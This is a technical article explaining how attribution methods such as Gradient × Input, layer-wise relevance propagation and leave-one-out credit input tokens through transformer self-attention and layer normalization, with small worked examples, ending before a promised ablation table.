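# Attributing transformer outputs through self-attention: the value path and the attention weights

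## What a self-attention layer computes and what attribution asks

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, or any other sequence, as a list of tokens, such as words, pieces of words or patches of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. The transformer's characteristic component is the self-attention layer, in which each position in the sequence collects information from other positions. An attribution method explains a single output of such a network by giving each input token a score for its contribution to that output. A reader can then see, for instance, which words of a film review pushed a classifier towards "positive".

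Self-attention makes attribution harder because it multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. A token can affect the output through its own value vector or by changing the attention weights on other tokens. Attribution methods for transformers differ in how they credit the second effect, and some ignore it.

### Inside the layer

The network first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each later layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back, so the vector at a position is always the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions, using several heads that run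 in parallel. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying them by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and summing the results, so one can study a single head on its own.

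A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices. The products are a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The entry $Z_{ji}$ is an attention logit. It is large when the query at position $j$ points in the same direction as the key at position $i$. The softmax works along each row, exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum:

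$$A_{ji} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ji})}{\sum_{k}\exp(Z_{jk})}.$$

The attention weights in a row are therefore positive and add up to 1, and $A_{ji}$ is the weight on source position $i$ for query position $j$. The output at position $j$ is a weighted average of the value vectors, $O_j = \sum_i A_{ji}V_i$.

The original transformer divides the dot product of each query and key by $\sqrt{d}$. If the components of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small. Scaling reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, so it still affects any attribution method that uses gradients. The original design also uses masking in the decoder, which generates text from left to right, so that no position can draw on later ones. Vaswani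 and colleagues set the forbidden logits to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which gives the masked tokens zero weight and increases the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1. Researchers can also use masking as a convenient way to delete a token.

### Two routes from a token to the output

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head performs two separable operations. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head moves information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. This separation applies to the parameters but not to the tokens, because the same token vector enters both operations.

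A source token $i$ can affect the output $O_j$ at query position $j$ by two paths. The value path runs through the token's value $V_i$ and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The routing path runs through its key, which enters $Z_{ji}$ and so changes the weights. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) describes the same split, noting that a head's output depends on the input tokens once explicitly and once through the softmax, which it calls a gating term. The token at position $j$ also contributes a query, which can only affect the routing. In self-attention, position $j$ is usually among its own sources, in which case one token acts through query, key and value at once. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (Do and Thai, 2026) calls the three effects value transport, key gating and query gating.

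Because the softmax makes the weights in a row add up to 1, the key of token $i$ changes the weight of every other source as well as its own. A token whose value vector contributes nothing can still take weight away from a token whose value vector contributes a lot. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, for this reason, the attention pattern is strictly speaking a function of all the source tokens.

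### What an attribution method has to deliver

Let $f(x)$ be the output to be explained, usually a single number such as the logit of a predicted class or word. An attribution assigns a score to each input token, positive if the token raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Most methods in use also require the scores to add up to $f(x)$, or to the difference between $f(x)$ and the output for some reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and argue that each one depends on a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent, or about how a quantity should pass backward through the network. Two methods that make different choices can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

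Gradient × Input is the cheapest method of the kind. It multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × Input scores a token, which is a vector, by taking the dot product of that vector and the gradient. If $f$ is a weighted sum, $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the score for $x_i$ is $w_i x_i$, which is the right answer. For a curved function, the derivative describes the function only near the input. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The function rises by about 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but its derivative at $x = 1$ is about 0.034, so Gradient × Input scores the input as nearly irrelevant even though it accounts for the whole rise.

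Products cause a different problem. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, Gradient × Input gives each factor a score of 1, so the total is 2, twice the output. Sarpong and Commey use this function to show how much attribution depends on conventions. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, gives each factor ½ if the reference is $(0, 0)$ but gives all the credit to $x_2$ if the reference is $(1, 0)$. Both answers are correct for their respective references. An attention head sums products $A_{ji}V_i$, so this ambiguity arises once for every source token.

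Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, takes a different approach. It starts at the output with a quantity called relevance, equal to $f(x)$, and passes it backward layer by layer according to a fixed rule for each type of layer. In a linear layer with outputs $y_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, the basic rule splits the relevance of each output unit in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

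$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_{k} w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

Suppose that a layer has inputs 2 and 1, with weights 2 and −1. Its output is 4 − 1 = 3, and if that 3 is also the output of the network, the rule assigns relevance 4 to the first input and −1 to the second. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, since contributions that nearly cancel would otherwise produce enormous scores.)

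The rule satisfies conservation, which LRP requires of every layer. This means that the total relevance leaving a layer equals the total entering it. If every layer conserves relevance, the scores of the input tokens add up to $f(x)$. Conservation is a fairly weak check because it constrains only the total, not how relevance is divided among the tokens. A rule that assigned all relevance to the first token of every sentence would pass.

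Gradient × Input and LRP are closer relatives than their descriptions suggest. Ali and colleagues start from the chain rule, $\partial f/\partial x_i = \sum_j (\partial y_j/\partial x_i)(\partial f/\partial y_j)$, and multiply both sides by $x_i$. Write $g_{ij}$ for the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$. Since $\partial f/\partial y_j$ equals $R_j/y_j$, the result is a propagation rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, g_{ij}}{y_j}\, R_j.$$

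In a linear layer, $g_{ij}$ equals $w_{ij}$ and the formula becomes the basic LRP rule, so the two methods can differ only where the network is nonlinear. Ali and colleagues use the formula to check conservation one component at a time. They find that the transformer components where Gradient × Input breaks conservation are attention heads and layer normalization, which rescales the vectors.

### Removing tokens instead

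One can also skip the backward pass, delete a token and see what happens. The leave-one-out score of token $i$ is the change in the output,

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that token. In the linear layer above, removing the first input takes the output from 3 to −1, a score of 4, and removing the second takes it from 3 to 4, a score of −1. These are the LRP scores, and You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, note that the match is exact for linear functions in general. They treat leave-one-out as the reference that faster methods should approximate. It depends only on what the network computes, never on how someone has arranged the computation, but it costs one extra forward pass per token, which is prohibitive for long inputs and large models.

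There are two reasons not to treat leave-one-out scores as the truth, though. First, leave-one-out removes each token from an otherwise complete input, so if two words carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing and both may score near zero. Second, "removing" a token has to be defined. You et al. mask text tokens out of the attention and set image pixels to zero, and they acknowledge that masking can produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training.

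Sarpong and Commey observe that no ground-truth attribution exists to measure a method against. Researchers often use perturbation curves to test a method's ranking of tokens instead. You et al. remove tokens one at a time in order of their scores and record the model's output after each removal. The output should fall quickly if the most relevant tokens go first, and stay high for as long as possible if the least relevant go first. The gap between the two curves, averaged over the steps, is the method's grade. Ali et al. run one of their tests in the opposite direction, starting from a sentence of placeholder tokens and restoring the original words, most relevant first. In another, they replace words with placeholders, starting with the smallest absolute scores, and measure the squared change in the output.

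### One head with two source tokens

A very small head is enough to compare these definitions. It has one query, $q = 1$, and two source tokens with keys $\ln 3$ and 0 and values 4 and 0. All vectors are one-dimensional, so $\sqrt{d} = 1$. The query comes from a third position that is not a source, and the output to explain is the head's output.

The logits are $\ln 3$ and 0. Their exponentials are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 0 = 3$.

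Masking token 1 moves all the attention weight to token 2, whose value is 0, so the output drops to 0. The leave-one-out score of token 1 is 3, as expected. Masking token 2 instead moves all the weight to token 1, and the output rises to 4.

| Input | Attention weights | Output | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens | 0.75, 0.25 | 3 | |
| Token 1 masked | 0, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Token 2 masked | 1, 0 | 4 | −1 |

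Token 2 scores −1 although its value contributes $0.25 \times 0 = 0$ to the output. It lowers the output only by taking a quarter of the attention that would otherwise go to token 1, whose value is 4, which reduces the output by $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. The −1 is therefore entirely a routing effect, whereas in the linear layer it came from an input that itself contributed −1. Token 2 is a convenient test for any rule meant to explain attention, since a rule that uses only weights times values will give it a score of 0.

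The same arithmetic works for any head with one output number. Masking source $i$ keeps the other weights in proportion and scales them up by $1/(1 - A_i)$, and a line of algebra gives

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \frac{A_i}{1 - A_i}\,(V_i - O).$$

Under masking, a token's score depends on how far its value lies above or below the head's current output. Token 2's value of 0 is 3 below that output, so its score is negative rather than 0. If both tokens had the value 4, masking either one would change nothing, and both would score 0 even though together they supply the whole output. Do and Thai make the general point that moving attention between nearly identical tokens has little effect on a head's output.

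The score of −1 assumes that removing token 2 means masking it. Its key and value are already zero, so setting them to zero instead would change nothing and give a score of 0. Neither procedure is a mistake, but only masking stops the token from taking attention weight from the other tokens.

The query also affects the output. Setting it to 0 makes both logits 0 and both weights 0.5, so the output falls from 3 to 2. Setting the key of token 1 to 0 has the same effect, because the logit is the product of the query and the key. One unit of the output therefore depends on the query and this key together, and dividing it between them is the problem of $x_1x_2$ again, this time inside the attention weight.

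Perturbation curves are little help with any of this. The scores (3, 0) and (3, −1) rank the two tokens in the same order, so they produce identical curves, and a benchmark of that type can't show whether a method accounts for the routing effect. Benchmarks also differ in how they count the effect. If tokens are removed by masking, the rise from 3 to 4 improves the grade when You and colleagues remove the least relevant tokens first, but it would count as an error of 1 in the squared measure of Ali and colleagues.

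Leave-one-out doesn't divide the output correctly either, since its two scores add up to 2 and the output is 3. Multiplying weights by values gives scores of 3 and 0, which add up to the output but don't account for the query or the competition between the tokens. This leaves open how an attribution method should divide the 3.

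## The gradient of attention, split into its value and routing parts

Gradient × Input is one way to divide the 3, and it needs only the derivative of the head. That derivative splits exactly into a part for the value path and a part for the routing path. In the example, however, the resulting scores add up to 4.648 instead of 3, and the split of the routing credit between the two tokens depends on a number that has no effect on the head's output.

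### The three terms of the derivative

Take a single query position and drop its index, so that $O = \sum_i A_iV_i$. A small change in the input changes the values by $dV_i$ and the attention weights by $dA_i$, and the product rule gives

$$dO = \sum_i A_i\,dV_i + \sum_i V_i\,dA_i.$$

The first sum is the effect along the value path and the second is the effect along the routing path.

For the second sum, differentiating the softmax gives

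$$\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial Z_i} = A_k\,(\mathbf{1}_{k=i} - A_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{k=i}$ is 1 if $k = i$ and 0 otherwise. Raising the logit of token $i$ therefore raises its own weight and takes weight from every other token in proportion to what that token had. To get the effect on the output, multiply each of these changes by the corresponding value and add them up:

$$\frac{\partial O}{\partial Z_i} = \sum_k A_k\,(\mathbf{1}_{k=i} - A_i)\,V_k = A_i\,(V_i - O).$$

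This formula means that routing matters only where a token's value differs from the head's current output, which is the attention-weighted average of all the values. Extra attention to a token raises the output if the token's value is above the average and lowers it if the value is below. If the value equals the average, a small change in the token's logit has no effect, however large its attention weight.

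In the example the output is 3, so the derivatives are $0.75 \times (4 - 3) = 0.75$ for the logit of token 1 and $0.25 \times (0 - 3) = -0.75$ for the logit of token 2. As a check, raising the first logit by 0.1 should raise the output by about 0.075, and the actual rise is 0.073.

The derivative for token 2 is negative, like its leave-one-out score. The two always have the same sign for a head with one output number, because the leave-one-out score under masking is $A_i(V_i - O)/(1 - A_i)$, which is the logit derivative divided by $1 - A_i$. For token 2 that is $-0.75/0.75 = -1$, and for token 1 it is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. So the gradient at the logits reflects the competition between the tokens, which a score of weight times value misses, but problems arise when the gradient is carried further back.

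A logit is itself a product, $Z_i = Q \cdot K_i/\sqrt{d}$, so it can change through the query or through the key. Applying the product rule a second time gives all three terms:

$$dO = \underbrace{\sum_i A_i\,dV_i}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i A_i(V_i - O)\,(K_i\cdot dQ)}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i A_i(V_i - O)\,(Q\cdot dK_i)}_{\text{key}}.$$

Do and Thai define their value transport, query gating and key gating one level further back, as derivatives with respect to a token's vector. Let $x_m$ be the vector of token $m$ and $F_j$ the head's output at position $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix. Let $W_{VO}$ stand for the value and output matrices combined, and $W_{QK}$ for the query and key matrices combined, including the factor $1/\sqrt d$. Then

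$$\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_m} = \underbrace{A_{jm}W_{VO}}_{\text{value transport}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{1}_{m=j}\,W_{VO}\,\Sigma_j\,W_{QK}^\top}_{\text{query gating}} + \underbrace{A_{jm}W_{VO}\,(x_m - \mu_j)(W_{QK}^\top x_j)^\top}_{\text{key gating}},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the attention-weighted mean of the token vectors and $\Sigma_j$ is their attention-weighted covariance matrix. Value transport is simply the attention weight times a fixed matrix. Key gating has the same weight in front, so a token that receives almost no attention has almost no gradient through either route. It also contains the difference $x_m - \mu_j$, which is the counterpart of $V_i - O$. Query gating appears only when the token being changed is the one that supplies the query, and it depends on how much all the attended tokens differ from one another.

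The covariance matrix limits how changes in the query can affect the output. If the attended tokens differ along only one direction, a change in the query can, to first order, move the output along at most one direction, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many changes to the query have no first-order effect on the output through this term.

But the routing terms can reverse an attention layer's response to a small change, so the value-only rule omits more than a minor correction when it drops them from the gradient. Do and Thai looked for small differences in a token's vector that would shrink through the attention layer if the attention weights stayed fixed, but that grow when the weights respond. At one position in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional space in which every direction behaves this way. They also found such directions in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B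 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, mostly driven by the query. The comparison across models used only two prompts per model and randomly chosen subspaces, so it shows that such directions exist in ordinary models but gives little evidence of how common they are. It also measures the growth of perturbations rather than attribution.

Differentiating an attention head produces the factor $A_i(V_i - O)$. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) derive it in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* to study how language models train. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) use it for attribution in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, a method that sends the direction of a target word backward through separate query, key and value paths.

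### Why the scores add up to too much

The table below shows Gradient × Input for the example. The derivative for the query is $0.75 \times \ln 3 - 0.75 \times 0 = 0.824$.

| Quantity | Size | Derivative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Value of token 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Query | 1 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Key of token 1 | 1.099 | 0.75 | 0.824 |
| Key of token 2 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
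| Total | | | 4.648 |

The output is 3, so the scores sum to 1.648 more than the output. With the weights fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the values, and Gradient × Input is exact for weighted sums. The values' scores therefore sum to 3, and the scores of the query and keys add the extra 1.648.

The size of the excess also has a simple form. The scores of all the keys add up to $\sum_i A_i(V_i - O)Z_i$, because multiplying a key by its derivative reassembles the logit. The score of the query comes to exactly the same sum. If one treats the attention weights as probabilities, this sum is the covariance of the logits and the values:

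$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z, V) = \sum_i A_iZ_iV_i - \Big(\sum_i A_iZ_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i A_iV_i\Big).$$

In the example it is $3 \times 1.099 - 0.824 \times 3 = 0.824$. The head's total includes it twice, once for the query and once for the keys, which gives 1.648.

Ali and colleagues prove the general version as their Proposition 3.1. They let one sequence of tokens $x_i$ supply the keys and values and another sequence $x'_j$ supply the queries, and they leave out the value matrix, which they treat as a separate linear layer. The tokens $x_i$ then serve as values themselves. With $f$ as the output of the whole network, and in the notation used here, the proposition is

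$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(O_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(Z_j, x)^\top\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial O_j},$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance under the attention weights of query $j$. Conservation would require the last term to be zero. Ali and colleagues see no reason to expect that, since the logits are computed from the same tokens that serve as values.

The proposition assumes that the logits and the tokens $x_i$ are centered, meaning that both have mean zero under the attention weights of every query. The attention-weighted mean of the $x_i$ is the head's output, so this assumption would force the output to be zero. The result doesn't need it, however. Ali and colleagues explain that they assume centering mainly to get a simple equation, and they derive a more general one in their appendix. In that equation, the two extra terms are the mean of $(Z - \bar Z)\,x$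 and the mean of $Z\,(x - \bar x)$, where bars denote attention-weighted means. Each term is already a covariance, because it is enough to center one of the two factors. The example therefore still fits exactly, even though neither its logits nor its values have mean zero.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the two tokens exchange values, so that token 1 has the value 0 and token 2 has the value 4. The attention weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is now 1. The values receive (0, 1), but the query and the first key each receive −0.824, because the head gives most of its attention to the token with the lower value. The total is −0.648, which has the wrong sign for an output of +1. Ali and colleagues conclude that, in a whole network, some heads will be over-represented in the explanation and others under-represented.

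They also checked conservation on trained models by comparing the output with the sum of the Gradient × Input scores for each of many inputs. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of attention heads from that of layer normalization, which breaks conservation even more severely. Gradient × Input loses nearly all the relevance in layer normalization whenever the variance of the layer's input is well above the small constant that stabilizes the division.

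Giving each path a fixed share doesn't restore conservation in general. Jantsch and colleagues multiply the query, key and value paths by three weights that add up to 1, partly to keep the propagated quantities from growing out of control. With equal weights, the scores in the example would add up to a third of 4.648, or 1.549. Only a weight of 1 on the value path would give the correct total of 3 here. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of the softmax breaks completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the output, and they accept this in exchange for a more robust gradient.

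### Key scores and an arbitrary offset

Apart from the problem with the total, Gradient × Input can change the individual attributions even when the attention weights and the output stay the same. Adding $\ln 2$ to both keys in the example raises both logits by $\ln 2$. This doubles both exponentials, and the softmax divides out the factor of 2. The attention weights, the output and the derivatives with respect to the logits therefore do not change. But Gradient × Input multiplies these derivatives by the keys, which are now different.

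| Added to both keys | Keys | Query score | Key scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.099, 0 | 0.824 | 0.824, 0 |
| $\ln 2$ | 1.792, 0.693 | 0.824 | 1.344, −0.520 |
| $-\ln 3$ | 0, −1.099 | 0.824 | 0, 0.824 |

In the first row, token 1 gets all the credit that goes to the keys. In the second, token 1 gets more than the total and token 2 gets a negative score. In the third, token 2 gets all the credit. All three rows describe the same behavior of the same head, and nothing in that behavior favors one row over the others.

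The sum of the key scores stays at 0.824 throughout, as does the query score. This is because of another property of the softmax. Chen and colleagues prove as a lemma that the derivatives with respect to the logits in a row always add up to zero. A constant added to every logit therefore cancels out of any sum over the row, but it remains in the individual terms, which make up the attribution to tokens.

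Token 2 does lower the output by competing with token 1, but its negative score in the second row is an accident of the offset, not an improvement. Adding 4/3 to both keys would give token 2 a key score of exactly −1, matching leave-one-out, and other offsets could give it any other score.

This comes from the choice of reference, which Sarpong and Commey emphasize. Multiplying by the key compares it with a key of zero, which has no special meaning for a softmax. If each key were measured from the attention-weighted mean of the keys instead, the scores would be 0.206 and 0.618 whatever the offset. But using the mean is also a convention, and the new scores don't resemble leave-one-out either. Token 2 gets a positive score because its below-average key reduces the attention on its below-average value.

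How much of this reaches the input tokens of a real transformer depends on where the offset comes from. If it comes from a constant bias that the layer adds to every key, the scores of the token vectors don't include it, because the bias is a parameter and not part of any token. The bias gets its own score, which sums to zero over the row. If the offset comes from a component shared by all the source tokens, it does affect their scores. Such a component can move credit from one token to another without changing the head's output, as long as it doesn't enter the values or the query.

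### Saturation

The derivative describes what happens for small changes in the logits, and for a softmax this can be very different from what happens for large ones. With two source tokens, the routing derivative becomes

$$\frac{\partial O}{\partial Z_1} = A_1A_2\,(V_1 - V_2).$$

If $A_1$ is close to 1, then $A_2$ is close to 0 and so is the product. The same happens with any number of tokens. When one token gets nearly all the attention, the output nearly equals its value, so $V_i - O$ is close to 0 for that token, and the weight $A_i$ is close to 0 for all the others. The softmax has saturated, and the routing gradient is practically zero for every token in the row.

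Increasing the key of token 1 in the example, with everything else fixed, shows what this does to the scores. The last column gives how much the output falls when the query goes to 0. At that point both weights are 0.5 and the output is 2.

| Key of token 1 | Weight of token 1 | Output | Query score | Fall in output with query at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.099 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.824 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 3.810 | 0.542 | 1.810 |
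| 5 | 0.993 | 3.973 | 0.133 | 1.973 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 4.000 | 0.002 | 2.000 |

As the match between the query and the first key becomes stronger, the output depends more on the query, but the query's Gradient × Input score goes to zero. At a key of 10, half of the output depends on the query, but Gradient × Input assigns it less than a thousandth of that. The key of token 1 has the same score as the query in every row, so its score also goes to zero. The gradient also doesn't show that token 2 could draw attention away from token 1. Raising token 2's logit by 10 would lower the output from 4 to 2, while the derivative predicts a fall of 0.002.

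When the softmax saturates, Gradient × Input fails as it does for the curve $1 - e^{-5x}$, but only on the routing path. The derivative with respect to $V_1$ is $A_1$, which is largest at saturation. A gradient explanation of a saturated head is therefore almost entirely in terms of values, and close to what the value-only rule would give, although that rule ignores the routing by design. The covariance also vanishes, so the scores still sum to nearly the output (4.003 against 4.000 with a key of 10), and a conservation check would not reveal the failure.

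A routing gradient of zero is sometimes correct. Chen and colleagues point out that in a model that reads from left to right, the query at the first position has a gradient of exactly zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the query is. In a saturated head with several source tokens, the gradient is also close to zero, but a large enough change to the logits would redirect the attention completely. The two cases can't be told apart from the gradient alone, so methods that correct for saturation have to use changes of finite size.

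### Query, key and value gradients in trained models

Chen and colleagues measured the sizes of the three parts of the gradient. They studied the attention sink, a token, usually the first in the sequence, to which many heads give a large share of their attention regardless of its content. They trained language models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters and, at several points during training, recorded the size of the gradients at each position's queries, keys and values, averaged over layers. They made the same measurements on existing large models.

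The key and value gradients both peaked sharply at the first token, and the value peak was several times higher than the key peak. The query gradients were comparatively flat along the sequence, except at the first position, where they were exactly zero. At the input of the attention layer, where the three parts combine, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions.

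Their formulas account for much of this pattern. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that arrives at the head's output at position $t$. The gradients at the value and the key of a source token $s$ are

$$\nabla_{V_s} = \sum_t A_{ts}\,g_t, \qquad \nabla_{K_s} = \sum_t A_{ts}\,\big(g_t\cdot(V_s - O_t)\big)\,\frac{Q_t}{\sqrt d}.$$

Both sums run over all the later positions that attend to $s$, so a token that every later position attends to collects gradient from all of them. A query's gradient has no such sum because the query affects the output only at its own position. The key gradient contains the additional factor $V_s - O_t$. When position $t$ gives nearly all its attention to the sink, $O_t$ is nearly equal to $V_s$, so that position contributes its full gradient to the value and almost nothing to the key. This saturation would explain at least part of why the value peak is higher, although Chen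 and colleagues don't test it separately.

To test what happens when the value path carries less gradient, they trained a second 0.3-billion-parameter model with a modified layer that damps the gradients of short value vectors, which sinks tend to have. The gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the average at neighboring positions to about 6 times (medians over the layers). This is consistent with the value path carrying most of the excess, but the modification also shrinks the value vectors themselves, and the two models were trained separately.

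The measurements by Chen and colleagues don't support the conclusion that the value path also matters most for explanations. They study training gradients, which are the derivatives of the training loss, summed over a batch of many sequences. An attribution uses the derivative of one chosen output for one input, and Gradient × Input then multiplies it by the input. For example, a sink token with an attention weight of 0.99 and a value close to zero has a very large value gradient, but the multiplication brings its value score close to zero.

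## Holding the attention weights fixed

The value-only rule treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, so nothing passes through the routing path. In the example, the Gradient × Input scores would then add up to exactly 3. Ali and colleagues proposed the rule for transformers together with a similar one for layer normalization, and later papers call the combination CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. The value-only rule restores conservation in the attention head, but it gives inputs no credit for their effect on the attention weights.

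### How the rule works

The network first runs forward as usual, which fixes the attention weights $A$. With these as constants, the head's output $O_j = \sum_i A_{ji}V_i$ is an ordinary linear layer. Its inputs are the values and its weights are the attention weights. The basic LRP rule then applies, and each source token receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$R(V_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_i}{\sum_k A_{jk}V_k}\,R(O_j).$$

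If the values are vectors, the formula applies to each component separately. Relevance then passes from the values to the token vectors through the value matrix, which is another linear layer.

In the example, these are the scores of 3 and 0 that come from multiplying weights by values.

The formula contains no queries or keys, so they receive zero relevance. The token at the query position can still have a nonzero score, because in self-attention it usually supplies a value too, and the residual stream carries its vector past the head. The rule leaves out only the token's influence on the attention weights.

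Nobody has to program the formula. In a linear layer Gradient × Input and the basic LRP rule are the same, so it is enough to stop the software from differentiating the attention weights. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, this takes one changed line:

```
O = A.detach() @ V
```

The `detach()` call keeps the numbers in $A$ but cuts their link to the calculation that produced them. The forward pass gives the same output as before. In the backward pass, the derivatives with respect to the two values are still 0.75 and 0.25, but no gradient reaches the query or the keys. Gradient × Input on the modified network gives the scores (3, 0).

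Detaching the attention weights also saves some computation. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, Ali and colleagues timed an explanation at 0.017 seconds with ordinary Gradient × Input and 0.014 seconds with the weights detached.

Holding the attention weights fixed removes the routing gradient and two problems it caused. Adding a constant to all the keys no longer moves credit between tokens, because it leaves the attention weights unchanged. Softmax saturation no longer matters either, since the rule never differentiates the softmax.

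### Whose content produced the output?

The value-only rule can't produce the −1 that leave-one-out gives token 2, because it holds the attention pattern fixed. Its scores, (3, 0), measure how much of the output each token's content produced under that pattern, and token 2's content produced none. The −1 describes a different situation, in which token 2 is absent.

Changing the values in the example while keeping the attention weights at 0.75 and 0.25 shows how much the two kinds of score can differ.

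| Values | Output | Value-only scores | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, −1 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 4 | 1 | 0, 1 | −3, 1 |

When both values are 4, the value-only scores seem more sensible, since leave-one-out gives no credit to either of two interchangeable tokens.

The value-only rule does much worse in the last row, where token 1 receives three quarters of the attention but has a value of 0. The rule gives token 1 a score of 0, yet removing it would raise the output from 1 to 4.

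### An earlier version for gates

Ali and colleagues point to a precedent in long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a memory vector $c_t$, which it updates by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors component by component. The vector $g_t$ holds new content, and the gates $i_t$ and $f_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays. Both gates depend on the input, so an attribution method has to divide credit between a gate and the content that it multiplies, just as it does between an attention weight and a value.

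In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), Arras and colleagues gave all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. Ali and colleagues say this approach had a theoretical justification and better empirical results than gradient-based methods, particularly Gradient × Input. They applied it to transformers by treating the attention weight as a gate on the token.

The omission also carries over to attention. If a word's only effect in an LSTM is to close the forget gate and erase what came before, it gets no credit for that. The problem is more widespread in attention because a token can only receive attention by taking it from other tokens, whereas an LSTM gate can open without closing another.

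### The same treatment for layer normalization

Layer normalization causes an even larger break in conservation, and Ali and colleagues repair it in the same way. The layer subtracts the mean $\bar x$ of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every component of $x$ doubles both the numerator and the standard deviation, so the output hardly changes. This is fatal for Gradient × Input. The sum of its scores is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input is scaled up, and here that rate is almost zero. The fraction of relevance that survives the layer is $\varepsilon/(\mathrm{Var}[x] + \varepsilon)$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, this is about one part in a million.

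The individual scores needn't be small, since they can cancel. Suppose the components are 3, 1 and 2, and the output to explain is the first normalized component, 1.22. Gradient × Input gives scores of 0.61, 0.20 and −0.82, which add up to zero.

The LayerNorm rule treats the standard deviation as a constant. What remains is a linear layer that subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. The fixed number cancels out of the basic LRP rule, leaving

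$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\mathbf{1}_{i=j} - 1/N)}{x_j - \bar x}\,R(y_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of components. The scores in the example become 2.45, −0.41 and −0.82, which add up to 1.22. The second component has changed sign. Raising it lowers the first output by raising the mean, but it also reduces the spread of the components, which raises the first output. The rule counts only the effect on the mean. In code, the change is again a single `detach()`, this time on the square root.

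This part of CP-LRP is much less controversial than its treatment of attention. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) rejects the value-only rule but still holds the standard deviation constant, and derives this choice from a Taylor expansion. Expanding the division around the actual input assigns nearly all the relevance to a constant term that belongs to no input. Expanding around zero instead lets each component keep its own relevance.

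### The 2022 ablation

Since CP-LRP changes two things, its results alone don't show that freezing the attention weights helps. Ali and colleagues therefore tested each rule separately and both together, with ordinary Gradient × Input in all other layers. They used seven text datasets and two graph datasets. The text classifiers started from the embeddings of BERT, a pretrained language model, and reached test accuracies of 81.3% on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB, which contains longer film reviews.

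The table shows the results of the activation test, which restores the original tokens or graph nodes, most relevant first. The score is the area under the curve of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, and higher is better.

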